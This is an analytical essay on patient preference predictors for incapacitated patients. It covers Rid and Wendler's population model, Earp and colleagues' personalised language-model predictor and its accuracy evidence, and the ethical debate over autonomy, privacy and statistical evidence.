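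Analysts would then fit a statistical model relating the respondents' characteristics to their preferences. Rid and Wendler leave the choice of method open. In one of their examples, a 57-year-old woman with a college education is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1 per cent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The model would use her characteristics and prognosis to estimate the probability that she would want treatment.

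Her doctors and surrogate would receive this estimate during shared decision-making, in which they are jointly responsible for the choice. They could treat it as one more piece of information or as a default recommendation. The surrogate would keep the legal right to decide either way, so Rid and Wendler believe existing law in many countries would already allow this use. The 2007 paper had also raised the more radical possibility of replacing surrogates with the indicator. *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions* (2014), a companion paper, presents the ethical argument for the more modest role. Critics object that statistics about a group, however accurate, cannot respect an individual's autonomy.

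Families might also worry that a hospital would adjust the predictor to save money or free up beds. Rid and Wendler propose that an independent non-profit organisation run it and investigate complaints. They would put a version online so that people could enter their own details and see what it predicted.

### Whether it would be more accurate

Rid and Wendler argue that a statistical model could predict patients' choices more accurately than surrogates do. They reason that the preferences of the average person predict a patient's choice about as well as a surrogate does, and that characteristics such as age, gender and race are associated with different preferences. A model that takes these characteristics into account should therefore do better than either. They support this hypothesis with research from many other fields comparing human judges with statistical formulas. By their summary,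 the formula is more accurate 60 per cent of the time and equally accurate the other 40 per cent.

The last step is weak because a characteristic can be associated with people's preferences without improving the predictions. Suppose that 20 out of 100 patients are strongly religious, and that 11 of them would refuse a treatment, compared with 64 of the other 80. Religion is associated with preferences here, because 55 per cent of the religious patients would refuse and 80 per cent of the others would. But refusal is still the best guess for everyone, and it is correct for 75 patients whether or not the model includes religion. Including religion helps only if most religious patients would want the treatment. If only 8 of the 20 would refuse, predicting refusal for everyone is correct for 72 patients, and predicting acceptance for the religious ones raises this to 76.

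Accuracy may therefore improve only modestly even if Rid and Wendler are right about which characteristics matter. The estimate could still be more useful to a family. In the first version of the example, the relatives of a religious patient would learn that the chance of refusal was only 55 per cent, and would have good reason to rely more on their own memories of the patient.

The predictor would also need good information about the patient, much of it from the surrogate. Relatives may not know how much the patient feared suffering, and may project their own religious beliefs onto the patient just as they project their treatment preferences. Rid and Wendler point out that age, gender and race are easy to establish without the family's help. If these are enough to predict preferences, the problem is small. But age and gender were among the variables that made little difference in the studies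 of older outpatients, and a model that relied on the patient's deeper attitudes would be open to some of the same errors that surrogates make. Doctors could also disagree about the medical inputs, such as whether a treatment's burden is intermediate or high.

Rid and Wendler propose to settle the question with a pilot study. Researchers would survey people in one area, build a model, and compare its predictions with the stated preferences of competent patients and with their surrogates' guesses. Ideally, a randomised trial would then test how different ways of using the predictions affected surrogates and clinicians. Rid and Wendler expect the pilot to cost several million dollars and a national version perhaps several tens of millions, followed by at most a few million a year. They compare this with the about $220 billion that the United States spent on end-of-life care in 2007. The country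 could afford a predictor, but whether it would be worth the money depended on results nobody had yet. In 2025, a Swiss team tested a machine-learning model of this general kind.

The annual costs are based on the assumption that a smaller survey every five to ten years would keep the model up to date. This may be too infrequent, since Houts and colleagues saw the most common preferences shift within two years. But they followed the same people as they grew older, and a model that includes age may already allow for some of that shift. Skolarus and colleagues found that preferences among older Americans as a whole changed little between 2012 and 2018.

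### Other versions of the idea

Lamanna and Byrne (2018), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, proposed replacing the survey with existing data. Their "autonomy algorithm" would use machine learning to combine information from electronic health records and social media, and estimate the confidence that a patient would consent to a treatment. This would avoid the expense of asking thousands of people about imagined illnesses, and could draw on far more cases. It would also include information about the patient's own life, a step towards the personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues propose. But a treatment record does not always show what the patient wanted, because a relative may have made the decision or the patient may have accepted whatever the doctor recommended.

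In *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?*, McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues (2020) imagine a program called CareDecider that a patient appoints in advance by signing the kind of form that normally names a relative. In their example, a woman is in a coma after a car accident and would probably need artificial nutrition for the rest of her life. She had told the program that she was strongly religious, and 97 per cent of the strongly religious patients in its database want life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. Partly for this reason, the program reports with 94 per cent confidence that she would want to be kept alive.

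Shalowitz and colleagues had similarly suggested that people could say in an advance directive whether they would rather have a surrogate or the indicator decide. Appointing the program would answer the complaint that it is used without the patient's permission. But it would help only people who plan ahead, and someone willing to fill in CareDecider's form could also say directly whether she would want artificial nutrition in a coma. McElfresh and colleagues describe a second program, PrefList, which would use much the same model just to choose which questions to ask each patient, and would show doctors only the patient's own answers.

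A method less closely related to the population predictor would estimate how patients will rate their lives after treatment, instead of which treatment they would choose. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict patients' own later ratings of outcomes such as pain, mobility and satisfaction. The idea is that if we know how a patient would judge life after an operation, we know whether they would want it. A practical advantage is that patients who recover can fill in a questionnaire, so researchers can check the prediction against a real outcome, not just an answer about an imagined case.

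The models were only moderately successful. The usual measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best AUROCs the studies reported ranged from 0.42 to 0.94, with a median of 0.77. Many studies concerned joint or spinal surgery, and all the patients had capacity, so the results may not apply to someone who is unconscious in intensive care.

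Patients' ratings before the treatment were usually among the strongest predictors of their ratings afterwards, and demographic variables rarely ranked near the top. That is mildly discouraging for a population predictor that relies on age, gender and race, although a characteristic that predicts later satisfaction badly could still predict choices well. Relying on earlier ratings is also a practical problem for this version of the idea, because many patients who arrive unconscious will never have filled in such a questionnaire.

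Even a perfect forecast of someone's later quality of life would not be enough to predict what they would choose. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would restore her to excellent health, and two people who expect the same life after surgery may disagree about whether it is worth a one-in-five risk of dying during the operation. Such a forecast seems more useful for judging a patient's best interests than for substituted judgment.

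## The case for a language model of the individual patient

A population predictor gives the same answer for any two patients with the same prognosis and recorded characteristics. Suppose S and a colleague of the same age, religion and education are both in a persistent vegetative state. The predictor would make the same prediction for both, even if S had often told friends that she would want every possible chance and her colleague had often said the opposite.

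Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised predictor, or P4, in 2024 to use this kind of information. They would train a language model on text written by or about the patient, then use it to predict what the patient would choose. They think a P4 could be right about people whose views are unusual for their background, and that it could also cover situations that no survey had covered, because the model might pick up a general pattern in someone's preferences. They also believe that using a P4 would respect the patient's autonomy better than using a population predictor. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues published a long reply to their critics, but they had not yet finished a prototype.

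### Training a model on one person's text

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. The estimates depend on a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the model's estimates with the words that come next in real text, and changes the parameters slightly to raise the model's estimates for those words. Fine-tuning continues this process with a smaller, more specific body of text.

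Suppose S once wrote to a friend, "Even if I couldn't talk any more, I'd want to live." After "I'd want to", the original model might give "live" a probability of 0.2. Fine-tuning on her messages might raise this to 0.4. Fine-tuning reduces the sum of −log *p* over all the words in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word she wrote. For "live", −log *p* would fall from 1.61 to 0.92. But every word counts equally in that sum, including thousands about dinner plans and train times. The model will therefore mostly learn how S writes about everyday life, and the hope is that it also picks up opinions that bear on her treatment.

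The 2024 paper describes fine-tuning as a process that affects the last few layers of the model, which are the final stages in its processing of a text. Developers can also update every layer, or leave the original parameters alone and train a small set of additional ones. A common way to do the latter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If a layer contains a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, or 16 million, LoRA might express the change to it as the product of a 4,000-by-8 grid and an 8-by-4,000 grid, which together contain only 64,000. A hospital could then keep one general model for all patients and a fairly small additional file for each. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues treat the number of layers to update as a design choice.

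Models of academics inspired the proposal. Some of the researchers behind it had fine-tuned a model on the published work of three of them, and it seemed to adopt their style and ways of arguing. Another team fine-tuned a model on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and its answers to new questions were convincingly similar to his. These are favourable cases, because a philosopher's collected works are full of reasoned positions on the subjects people then ask the model about, whereas most 26-year-olds have written almost nothing about tube feeding.

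### What would go into a P4

Earp and colleagues list five versions of the P4, which use different data and could be combined. S could supply some but not all of the data.

| Data | What there would be for S |
|---|---|
| The patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, with records of past choices and transcripts of conversations with doctors | Probably a lot, but little about serious illness |
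| The patient's answers, while competent, to questions about imagined treatments | Nothing, unless someone had thought to ask a healthy young woman |
| The patient's choices in experiments that force trade-offs, perhaps in the form of a game on a phone | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Answers from relatives and friends about what the patient would want | Answers from her husband and parents, who disagree |
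| Any of the above, added to a model already trained on population data | Whatever she has from the other rows, if someone had built the population model |

The experiments in the third row are discrete choice experiments. A participant might choose between two years of life with constant breathlessness and one year in comfort, then consider many similar pairs with different numbers. The choices show how much survival the person would give up for comfort, which they may not be able to say if asked directly.

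Relatives' answers are the only medically specific information that the staff could still collect about S. The model would have to weigh her husband's account against her parents', so the family's disagreement would become a technical question about how much each of them should influence the prediction. The fifth version seems more promising for someone like her. Where her own writing gave no indication, the prediction would draw on what similar people have said about treatment rather than on the general text the original model was trained on.

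Other material in the data could also outweigh the medical information. Fine-tuning can make several passes, or epochs, over a text, and Earp and colleagues suggest giving more relevant sources more passes. Suppose a patient had written 500,000 words of emails and 2,000 words of answers to a medical questionnaire. With one pass over each, the questionnaire would make up 0.4 per cent of the training text. With 20 passes over the questionnaire, its share would rise to about 7 per cent. More passes would raise it further, but with too many the model may memorise the answers and do no better on a new situation. Developers would have to find the best balance by testing P4s on competent people, and then assume that it also suits patients who can no longer answer.

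### What would come out

A P4 would predict the patient's treatment preferences, such as whether S would want tube feeding to continue. It would also predict her process preferences, such as how far she would want her family to be involved. The latter might be useful to a family that cannot agree, although it would be circular to ask the model whether S would have wanted anyone to consult it.

The remaining output is how certain the patient is about these preferences and how strong they are. For example, S might care more about sparing her parents distress than about which treatment she receives. The patient's certainty is different from the model's. A P4's data might contain good evidence that S was torn about life in a vegetative state, or no evidence of her views. The P4 could give a 50 per cent chance that she would want treatment in either case, but the family would learn something about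 her only in the first. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to report its own confidence too, because language models can sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues also narrow what a P4 should predict. Responding to the philosopher Schwan, they say it should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose something else. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse intravenous drugs. This is sensible, but it makes a P4 harder to test. A P4 that rightly disregarded the fear would be marked wrong in the usual tests, because the patient would have refused the drugs.

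### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Prompting means putting information about the patient into the model's input along with the question, without changing the model's parameters. The information can be anything that fits, including old emails, but researchers have mostly used material they collected for the purpose, such as interviews or answers to dilemmas.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran a large test of prompting outside medicine. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, they used an automated voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. In the paper's current version, which uses a 2026 model,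 69.4 per cent of the answers matched the participant's own. When the model had only demographic information, 60.4 per cent matched, hardly better than the 59.3 per cent for always giving the most common answer. Several of the researchers have since founded companies that develop such simulations, but they collected the data before that.

Prompting may require less than two hours of a person's time. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words on average, accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 a sample of answers from a discrete choice experiment. Its accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample questions to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off.

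Answers to dilemmas do not always help, however. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that showing language models 20 of a person's moral decisions about kidney allocation barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 76 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the task. The examples therefore contained enough information about the person, but prompting failed to extract it.

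Fine-tuning and prompting can also work together. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, then prompted it with the interview and survey of a participant outside the training data. Its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. This kind of fine-tuning teaches a model how people's accounts of themselves generally relate to their answers, so it needs data from many people but very little from the patient. This approach resembles the fifth version of the P4 more than the original idea of training on one person's emails.

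The P4 now in development has also moved away from the patient's existing writing. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, where Earp works, describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns someone's priorities by taking them through structured scenarios. The tool tracks how much they value longevity, comfort, independence and not being a burden in different situations, and shows which of these led to each suggestion. The page reports 86.7 per cent agreement between an early prototype and participants, but does not describe the test.

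The choice of method therefore affects who can benefit. Fine-tuning needs a lot of the patient's existing writing but no new effort, so S's family could still ask for it. An interview or a set of scenarios takes a few minutes to a couple of hours, but the patient must be competent, so it is too late for S. The staff could still search her messages for relevant passages and put those in a prompt. If they found only the one sentence to her friend about wanting to live, they might as well show it to her husband and parents directly. For people who can still answer questions, the obvious alternative is to record their answers as instructions, which is part of the thinking behind the title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*.

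### Can a model of someone's words predict their choices?

Earp and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models should in principle be able to predict medical preferences, given good enough data, because prediction is their main function. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, replies that prediction is also the main function of models of the earth's atmosphere, and that it would be absurd to expect those to predict medical preferences. He sees no reason why training a system to predict the next word should make it good at predicting what a patient would choose.

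He is right that the argument moves too quickly, but the comparison is a little unfair. Unlike data about the atmosphere, the text that language models learn from includes many people explaining what they want and why. Park and colleagues' results suggest that some of what models learn from this text applies to particular individuals. Their model could sometimes find the answer to a survey question in the transcript and sometimes inferred it. For example, it could infer that a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

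The same study gives some support to Sharadin. Participants played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with someone else. Interviews and surveys did not help the model predict their choices, and its predictions were no closer than guessing the average choice for each game. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when something is at stake. If treatment decisions are like this, a P4 could predict people's answers to a questionnaire well and still be poor at predicting what they would do in hospital.

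The best-known figure from this research, about 85 per cent, is easily mistaken for plain accuracy. It is a ratio, meaning that the simulations matched participants' answers 85 per cent as often as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues cite this figure from an earlier version of the study and remark that a P4 with that accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. They explain the ratio at one point but treat it as plain accuracy elsewhere. In the current version, participants gave the same answer again 79.5 per cent of the time and the interview simulations matched their answers 69.4 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of 87 per cent. Surrogates' 68 per cent is a plain share of correct predictions, so it is not comparable with either ratio. Nor is it directly comparable with the 69.4 per cent, which concerns different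 questions, many with more than two possible answers.

### Sensitivity to wording

Language models can give different answers to the same question if someone changes the punctuation, the politeness or a single word. Sharadin mentions a finding that models were more likely to give inaccurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. He adds that the best wording differs from model to model, and that fine-tuning can change which wordings work. A P4 might therefore need a different set of questions for each patient, with no obvious way to check them.

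In S's case, her parents might ask whether she would want the doctors to let her starve, and her husband might ask whether she would want a machine to keep her body going for decades. The wording could lead the model to give each the answer they expected. Earp and colleagues reply that wording also influences people, that staff could learn how to ask, and that developers can combine the answers to many versions of a question. If six of ten neutral wordings produced a prediction that S would want treatment and four produced the opposite, the family should hear that the model has no clear answer. This would deal with much of the problem, though all ten wordings could still produce the same wrong answer.

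Sharadin raises the related difficulty that each of the five versions of the P4 can be built in several reasonable ways, and the resulting models will sometimes disagree about the same patient. Clinicians would need a principled way to decide which to believe. Hospitals could adopt whichever model proves most accurate at predicting what competent people would choose, provided they do so before anyone sees its prediction for a particular patient. Otherwise a family or a doctor could keep trying models until one gave the answer they wanted.

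### Falling back on the typical view

The critics Starke and Jox point out that a fine-tuned model might still give the view most common in its original training data, even if the patient believed the opposite. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem that developers could fix by updating more layers or training for more epochs. That may work if the patient's text contains a clear opinion. If it contains none, extra training can't add one, and the answer has to come from something else the model has learned.

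Park and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing their simulations with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations that used only demographic information agreed with the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the actual person 61 per cent of the time. When the model had both an interview and a survey, it agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent of the time. Detailed information therefore greatly reduces the problem, but even with it, the simulated answers varied somewhat less from person to person than the participants' real ones.

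This weakens one of the main claims for the P4. Earp and colleagues say that, given enough information about the patient, the prediction can be right even if the patient resembles no one else. In practice, the model has to fill any gaps in that information with what it has learned from other people, and for S the gaps would probably include the question her family needs answered. The P4 would then amount to a population predictor based on an unknown population, with its answer presented as hers. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, say it is still unclear whether language models can predict individual patients' choices when their preferences differ, or only the average choice.

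### The demand for certainty

Rzepiński and colleagues, who also responded to the 2024 paper, compare the P4 unfavourably with gene therapy. They argue that gene therapy relies on knowledge of what causes a disease, while a P4's predictions rest only on an analogy between what someone wrote in the past and what they would want now. They think such an analogy can never guarantee that a decision matches the patient's preferences, and that statistical accuracy is not enough.

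This is the least convincing of the technical objections. Earp and colleagues point out that doctors regularly use treatments they know work without knowing exactly why. A husband who says his wife would refuse a feeding tube because she hated depending on others is also reasoning by analogy. No surrogate could meet a standard of certainty, and advance directives would often fail it too.

Sharadin also worries that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions could succeed by making people's preferences easier to predict. He compares the P4 with the recommendation systems of video platforms, which may change what their users like as well as respond to it. A P4 that a family first consults after the patient has lost consciousness cannot influence the patient in this way. The worry applies much more to the co-pilot, which would suggest treatments to people whose views are still forming.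 Someone repeatedly told that they value comfort over living longer may start to believe it.

### Privacy and consent

Earp and colleagues would prefer patients to give permission while they are still competent. Patients could decide whether anyone may build a P4 of them, which data it may use and how much weight it should have compared with their surrogate. For example, someone might allow health records but exclude social media posts more than ten years old because those posts no longer reflect their views.

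Most people will not have done this. The 2024 paper lists four options: ask the surrogate or next of kin for permission, use only publicly available information, go ahead without permission, or not use a P4. It does not choose among them, saying only that hospitals should start by following existing legal and ethical standards. The 2026 reply says that initial use should require explicit consent, from the patient or a proxy, for each type of data.

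In S's case the proxy would probably be her husband, who is on one side of the dispute. He could agree to the use of her emails but not her messages to her mother, and her parents might suspect him of choosing the data that suited him. He or someone else would also have to go through messages she never meant them to read, some perhaps about the marriage. An independent person could select the data instead, but S would have no more say in the selection than if her husband made it.

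Her messages also contain other people's secrets. Berger, another critic, asks who should have access to a patient's texts and private emails. Earp and colleagues answer that the right to privacy includes a right to share one's own data, so patients can consent. But S could not consent on behalf of a friend who had written to her about an abortion or a drinking problem, and a fine-tuned model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text. Developers could remove everything that other people wrote, but then replies such as "Same, I'd hate that" would not show what she would have hated. An interview largely avoids the problem, since the patient decides what to say about other people.

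Prompting also makes it easier to remove a message later. If S's friend objected to the use of a message, the staff could delete it from the prompt and ask the question again. With a fine-tuned model, they would normally have to repeat the training without it.

To protect patients' data, Earp and colleagues propose using models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so that no personal data need go to an outside company. The relatives and staff who have to collect S's messages could still read them, but a technology company could not store them or use them for something else. Running the model locally might not reduce accuracy much. Given the same interviews and surveys in the prompt, the commercial model that Park and colleagues used was right 72.8 per cent of the time, while a smaller model that anyone can download was right 69.0 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 75.2 per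 cent afterwards.

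## The objection that a prediction does not respect the patient's autonomy

Several philosophers and doctors would hesitate to use a patient preference predictor even if it protected everyone's privacy and was right more often than relatives are. Substituted judgment is meant to respect patients' former autonomy, and these critics think a correct prediction may fail to do so. Their reasons differ, and some would also count against a husband's guess about what his wife would choose.

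### Naked statistical evidence

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, starts from a puzzle about courts. A blue bus hits Jane's car in a city where the Blue Bus Company runs 99 per cent of the blue buses and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1 per cent. A somewhat reliable eyewitness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. If the witness is right 70 per cent of the time, the probability that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company is still (0.99 × 0.3) / (0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7), or about 98 per cent. A civil court normally needs only to find a claim more likely than not, yet most American courts would not hold the Blue Bus Company liable on this evidence. Legal scholars generally agree that Jane needs evidence about the particular bus that hit her, because the company's share of the city's blue buses is "naked" statistical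 evidence.

To show that medicine has a similar problem, Sharadin imagines a use of the population predictor that he stresses nobody has proposed. In his example, you have written an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care for exactly your current condition. The hospital's ethics board finds that 99.94 per cent of people like you would want that care, concludes that you were mistaken about your own preferences, and advises the doctors to provide it.

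If the board ignored your directive refusing treatment, you would seem to have a serious complaint, though it is hard to say what. Suppose that among 10,000 people like you, only 6 would really want to refuse. If one in a thousand of the others signed a refusal by mistake, there would be about 10 mistaken refusals and 6 genuine ones, so the board would probably be right that yours was a mistake. If you wrote the directive only to get the treatment you prefer, ignoring it would serve that purpose better than following it.

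One explanation of the complaint, which Sharadin calls the autonomy diagnosis, runs as follows:

1. Someone who decides for a patient on group statistics alone treats the patient's preferences as if membership of the group had caused them.
2. People form and revise their preferences for reasons, and belonging to a group does not cause them.
3. Treating people as if they had no such control over their preferences violates their autonomy.
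4. Deciding for a patient on group statistics alone therefore violates the patient's autonomy.

Sharadin does not endorse this argument. He is more tempted by a "debunking" diagnosis, which rejects the first premise. A dinner guest who has learnt that National Public Radio (NPR) listeners tend to prefer wine to ale might bring wine to a host who listens to it, without thinking that the radio determines what she likes to drink. If he explains the gift by saying only "I know you listen to NPR", she may feel insulted, because he seems to suggest that there is nothing more to her taste than that. But she has no good reason to stay offended once he adds that he wanted to bring something she would enjoy. On this view, statistics about a patient seem disrespectful because of what people take them to imply. Sharadin concludes only that anyone troubled by naked statistics in court should be troubled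 by the population predictor too.

The philosopher John, who commented on the paper, accepts the debunking reply but doubts that the insult would be as easy to remove when a life is at stake. A mother who hears that most women like her daughter would refuse treatment may resent it, no matter how tactfully the doctor explains it.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied to the critics in 2022. They treat the autonomy diagnosis as Sharadin's own view, which is a little unfair, but they answer it well. People born in the American Midwest might refuse aggressive treatment more often than people born in the Northeast. A predictor could use this without assuming that birthplace causes the difference, because birthplace may stand in for something harder to measure, such as a reluctance to burden others. A predictor that is sometimes wrong also does not imply that patients' characteristics fully determine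 their choices.

The first premise is hard to defend after this, but there is another explanation for the courts' reluctance. An eyewitness's report depends on which bus hit Jane, whereas the Blue Bus Company's share of the buses would be the same whichever bus had hit her. Similarly, the proportion of young women who would refuse tube feeding may be a good guide to most patients, but it would be the same whatever S, the 26-year-old in a persistent vegetative state, had thought about tube feeding.

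Jardas and colleagues also answer this version, arguing that hospitals and courts face different decisions. A court that finds against Jane leaves matters as they were, so the law can demand a particular kind of evidence from whoever wants a change. A patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease who needs a ventilator to survive pneumonia will either get one or not, and often neither is the default. Jardas and colleagues add that relatives can correct the prediction with what they know about the patient, unless the hospital treats it as binding. If a patient has no relatives and has left no record of their wishes, statistics may be the only evidence, and using them seems least objectionable in that case.

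This works for most hospitals, but not under a rule like Missouri's in *Cruzan*, where continued treatment was the default. A family relying on a population predictor to stop tube feeding there would be in much the same position as Jane.

The objection also applies to some of what relatives say. A husband who remembers what S said about her grandmother's last months gives evidence about S. But if he says that no 26-year-old would want to live like this, he is relying on a generalization about a group, probably without any data to support it.

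### Reasons the patient would recognise

John objects for a different reason, which is that autonomy depends on how we relate to our preferences. Most of them ultimately come from things outside our control, such as our upbringing, but he thinks we can still act on them autonomously if we endorse them. On a strong version of his view, as Earp and colleagues summarised it in 2024, people deciding for a formerly autonomous patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient took into account or would have taken into account. A population predictor uses any characteristic that improves its predictions, so it will sometimes rely on facts that the patient would have considered irrelevant. On this view, deciding on the basis of such a prediction fails to respect the patient even when the prediction is correct.

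One of John's examples is an elderly woman who has been an observant Catholic all her life. She may regard her faith, but not her age, as a reason to choose one treatment over another. Another woman, who is Catholic in name only and active in an organisation for older Americans, may regard her age as a reason but not her religion. The predictor would use both age and religion to predict what each woman would choose.

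Jardas and colleagues reply that this objection confuses evidence of what a patient wants with her reasons for wanting it. The predictor would treat the first woman's age as evidence of what she wants, without implying that age is a reason for her to want it. Relatives often do the same. A man who knows that his wife goes quiet when she dislikes a plan may take her silence as evidence that she would refuse, although it is not one of her reasons for refusing. If John's principle excluded such evidence, it would exclude much of what relatives know about patients.

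John could still insist that respect requires using only evidence the patient would accept. Jardas and colleagues reply that a surrogate's grounds for a decision have nothing to do with the patient's autonomy. They borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger on a train and coming to care strongly about whether she succeeds in life. If a friend of Parfit's then helped the stranger, the friend would fulfil Parfit's wish but would not be respecting his autonomy, because the stranger's success is not part of his life. Jardas and colleagues argue that a patient's treatment is part of the patient's life, but the surrogate's reasons for choosing it are not.

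Jardas and colleagues apply this to Tilquin, who is unconscious after a car accident. She was not proud of where she was born and did not want anyone to consider it when deciding for her. The predictor has a 75 per cent chance of identifying the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and a 55 per cent chance if it does not. They conclude that a surrogate who cared only about her autonomy would enter the birthplace. They treat her wish to keep it out as a separate consideration that the surrogate must weigh against her autonomy.

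This distinction is too sharp, because how others make decisions about a person's body is part of how they treat that person. If Tilquin's doctors had chosen the right treatment by tossing a coin, she could still reasonably complain. Jardas and colleagues also ask readers to imagine a game show in which a couple win a million dollars if one of them correctly guesses all the other's treatment preferences. Most contestants would want their partner to use whatever method worked. But the show rewards only correct answers, so we can learn little from it about whether the method matters in hospital.

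Tilquin's case does show the harm that John's principle could do. If the prediction left out birthplace, twenty more in every hundred patients like her would receive a treatment they did not want. A patient would have to object very strongly to the use of her birthplace to accept that.

### How far personal data would help

Earp and colleagues proposed the P4 partly to meet these objections. Personal data can answer the objection about naked statistics. If S had held different views about life in a vegetative state, her messages about illness would probably have been different, while the population's preferences would have been the same. Her messages are therefore evidence about her, just as an eyewitness's testimony is evidence about a particular bus.

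But this helps only if the prediction depends on those messages rather than on what the model has learned from other people. Developers could test this by removing or reversing the few relevant messages and checking whether the prediction changes. If it did not, the P4 would be giving S's family naked statistical evidence.

A P4 that passed this test would still generalise from other people to interpret what S wrote, but so would her husband. Rejecting all generalisation would rule out nearly every inference about a patient's wishes, including those that courts accept.

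Personal data do less to answer John's objection. Earp and colleagues discuss a milder version from the philosopher O'Neil, which requires only that patients would see the information as appropriately related to how their preferences formed, or at least would not reject it. They think a P4 meets this standard better than a population predictor does. That is true if the P4 relies on an email about a dying grandmother. But their proposal also allows purchasing and browsing histories, and a model might find that people who buy a certain brand of coffee tend to refuse feeding tubes. Although buying that coffee is a fact about S herself, she would not recognise it as a reason to refuse a feeding tube, just as she would not recognise her age as one.

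They suggest that a P4 might eventually identify the statements or behaviour behind each prediction. S's family could then take the email seriously and ignore the coffee. It would be simpler to leave shopping out of the data, even if that made the prediction slightly less accurate.

### Patients who do not want anyone to predict their choice

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds the defence by Jardas and colleagues convincing but thinks they missed an objection. Many people have strong preferences not only about their treatment but also about how others work out what they want. Someone might, for example, hate the idea of an algorithm reducing her to her age, race and income. Respecting her autonomy includes respecting this preference, which is a reason not to use the predictor for her. Mainz calls it a pro tanto reason,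 meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and allows that it may not be enough to reject the predictor.

Using personal data may make this problem worse. A woman who does not mind being compared with other women her age might strongly object to a program reading her messages. Earp and colleagues recognise this and add that choosing whether to have a P4 would itself be an act of self-determination.

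Jardas and colleagues also accept that a patient's opposition is a reason not to use a predictor, although they deny that it is a reason of autonomy. In practice, then, everyone agrees that doctors should take a known objection seriously. The disagreement matters most for patients like S, who had probably never heard of preference predictors. If hospitals need advance permission, they can hardly ever use a predictor for such patients. If they assume permission unless someone has objected, they will sometimes use one for people who would have hated the idea. Surveys suggest that most people would accept a predictor that made decisions more accurate, but inferring from this that S would have accepted one means relying on a naked statistic about her.

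Patients can have similar objections to a relative predicting their wishes. A man who has not spoken to his brother for twenty years may not want his brother to guess what he would choose, even if the guess is accurate.

### Whether matching a preference is enough

Annoni raised a more basic objection in two papers in 2024 and 2025. His argument is roughly this:

1. People exercise their autonomy by an act of self-determination, that is, by deciding something for themselves.
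2. A treatment that happens to match a person's preference is not such an act.
3. Giving incapacitated patients the treatment they would have preferred is therefore not a way of respecting their autonomy, however accurate the prediction.

An example with competent patients supports the second premise. Suppose two women would both agree to an operation. The surgeon asks the first and operates with her consent. He operates on the second without asking, because a model that is right 99 per cent of the time predicts that she would say yes. Both get the treatment they wanted, but he has wronged the second woman by making her decision for her.

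The obvious reply is that the surgeon could have asked her, but nobody can ask S. Jardas and colleagues make this point by distinguishing two ideas of autonomy. On the narrower idea, respecting autonomy means allowing people to make their own decisions, and a predictor cannot prevent a decision that the patient is unable to make. On the broader idea, it also means helping people's lives go according to preferences and values they endorse, which some philosophers call authenticity. A more accurate predictor would do this better. Earp and colleagues similarly speak of respecting patients "by virtue of their former autonomy".

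The reply shows that a predictor need not violate S's autonomy in the narrower sense, but much of Annoni's point still holds, since the predictor does not honour her autonomy in that sense either. It can still serve her interest in being treated in accordance with her values. Whether this interest counts as autonomy matters because a competent patient's refusal is normally decisive, even if her doctors and family think she is wrong. It is much less clear that a 70 per cent chance that she would have refused should have the same authority, and doctors might have to weigh it against other considerations, such as how she seems to feel now.

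Personal data do not change this argument. A P4 could learn from everything S ever wrote, including her message to a friend about wanting to live, but she would still not have made a decision about tube feeding, because she was telling a friend what she thought, not instructing her doctors. If she had asked in advance for a P4 to settle the question, that would have been an act of self-determination, just as appointing her husband would have been.

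Annoni's objection applies equally to relatives' guesses. If S's husband correctly infers that she would refuse, she has still not refused. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer his guess to a machine's. It challenges the usual justification for substituted judgment, except where the patient left instructions or chose who should decide.

In *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, Daus also argues that autonomy is more than getting what one prefers. He thinks it matters partly because it lets people live with integrity, by working out which of their preferences are worth more than others. Drawing on existentialist philosophy, he argues that thinking about death encourages people to do this, and that a P4 could weaken the autonomy of patients and surrogates by replacing their own thinking.

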